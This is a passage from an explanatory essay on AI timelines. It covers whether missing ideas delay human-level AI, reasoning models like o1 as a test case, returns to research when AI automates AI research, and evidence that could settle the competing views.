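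This last step is the weakest, because it assumes that one of the alternatives works. Knowing exactly what is missing does not guarantee a quick answer. Rosenblatt knew in 1962 that he needed a way to train the earlier layers of a network, but nobody made one popular until 1986.

A forecaster can allow for all this by combining the possibilities. Suppose that in mid-2026 they give present methods a 25% chance of reaching human level within five years. They assume that otherwise one new paradigm is needed, that the wait for it follows Alexander's rule, and that companies then need two years to make it work. The median date is around the end of 2032, or 2040 if two paradigms are missing instead of one, so saying only that "something is missing" hardly narrows the date.

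### Reasoning models as a test case

The most recent candidate for a new paradigm is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers already knew that a model often does better when told to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to do this well. During training, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer can be checked, and the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers become more likely.

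Some people had expected something like o1. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 in which AI systems would benefit from long chains of thought and from more computing at the time of use. But many informed people were surprised. Demski had thought the leading companies might be too committed to scaling to change course, and o1 was one of the main reasons he moved his forecast earlier.

Reasoning models changed some trends considerably. From 2019, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months, so it grew 3.3-fold per year. From 2024 it doubled about every four months, so it grew eightfold per year. Reasoning can't explain all of this speedup, because the faster trend includes models from before o1. The change in mathematics was more abrupt. o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from about 2% for earlier models.

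Whether this was a new paradigm depends on what one compares. Reasoning models are a refinement in the sense that they are still Transformers and still learn first by predicting text. But companies changed what they spent their computing on, and Sutskever describes the change as a move from one kind of scaling to another. Alexander includes it in his list of landmarks but does not count it as the Transformer's successor. If he did, the estimate would start from 2024, and the median wait for the next paradigm would be less than two years instead of nine.

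The case supports Alexander on speed. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months, using less training compute, whereas decades passed between backpropagation and AlexNet. But developers could add reasoning to models they already had, an advantage that a replacement for the language model would not have.

Reasoning models also show why an insight may not work until computers are powerful enough to train larger models. Epoch AI's review suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, because training can reward right answers only if the model sometimes produces them. Someone who tried the idea in 2019 might have concluded that it did not work.

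Sutskever thinks the method is still wasteful. A model may take thousands of steps on a problem and receive a single grade at the end, so it learns nothing until it has finished. He would add a value function, which estimates how well the attempt is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that abandoned a line of proof after a thousand steps could immediately learn not to start down it. But he says a value function only makes learning faster. Anything it can achieve is also possible without one, so it would not fix the poor generalisation that he considers fundamental.

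### Can AI find the missing ideas?

If AI takes over AI research, the past rate of insights may be a poor guide to the future rate. Economists and forecasters use a number *r*, the returns to research, to describe how much research improves software. Doubling the total research ever done on AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^*r*. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up research. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

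| *r* | Efficiency gain per doubling of research | Months for successive doublings, if the first takes 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Progress accelerates by itself when *r* is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below 1. With *r* at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the process before then. Epoch AI's review found that published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

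Anson Ho, who wrote the review, describes two errors in these estimates that have opposite effects. Many assume that software improves threefold a year, while his best guess is tenfold. Tenfold growth is about twice as fast as threefold on a logarithmic scale, so using his figure would roughly double *r*. But the estimates also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs. If half of the measured progress came from scale, correcting for that would halve *r*. After the review, Ho thought a self-sustaining acceleration was less likely than he had believed, though still possible. He gave about a 15% chance that AI software would become 100,000 times as efficient in a single year once AI does the research.

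Ho's main reason for doubt is that testing ideas takes compute. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large. If half the time in a research project goes to programming and half to waiting for training runs, AI that programs ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. AI researchers could get around this by choosing experiments better, or by improving training data and practice problems, which may depend less on scale. Ho doesn't know how much that would help.

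AI has already improved the training of AI in small ways. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a calculation used in training its Gemini models, which shortened the training by 1%. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent experiment on nanochat, his small language model, for about two days. The agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

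The agent's 11% gain in two days equals about five weeks of progress at a threefold improvement per year. But the model was tiny, so each experiment took minutes, and a company can't run 700 experiments in two days on its largest model. The agent also mostly adjusted settings that Karpathy had not yet tuned as well as he could.

There is thus good evidence that AI can speed up the search for small improvements, but very little evidence about whether it can find an advance as important as the Transformer. The 2026 results in mathematics give some reason to expect more than small improvements, though ideas are much easier to check in mathematics than in AI research.

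### What would settle the dispute

Several people in this dispute have made testable claims. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) mentions the most demanding test, which Hassabis calls the Einstein Test. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

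| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | Larger models of the same design take on long jobs whose results no program can check | A tenfold larger training run brings little improvement outside mathematics and programming |
| One or two ideas are missing (Hassabis, Sutskever) | A model that keeps learning after training becomes reliable at unfamiliar jobs | Scale alone removes the gaps, or developers solve continual learning and models still fail in the same ways |
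| Language models are the wrong base (LeCun, Marcus) | A system built differently overtakes them at planning or physical work with similar computing power | Robots and agents built around language models master those tasks |
| Much is missing, and nobody knows how much (Benson-Tilsen) | Models go on solving problems for years without producing a concept that specialists adopt | A model passes the Einstein Test or founds a new branch of a science |
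| A brain-like algorithm arrives suddenly (Byrnes) | A small team's system learns a wide range of skills from scratch, about as fast as a person | Useful partial versions appear in products over several years |

Some of this evidence should come soon. If AGI does not exist by the end of 2029, that would count against Hassabis's date, though less against his view of what is missing. Sutskever's company will have to show whether its research works on a large computer. Byrnes's view is the hardest to test in advance, because he expects nothing unusual to be visible until shortly before human-level AI arrives. Another five years without a brain-like algorithm would be only weak evidence against him.
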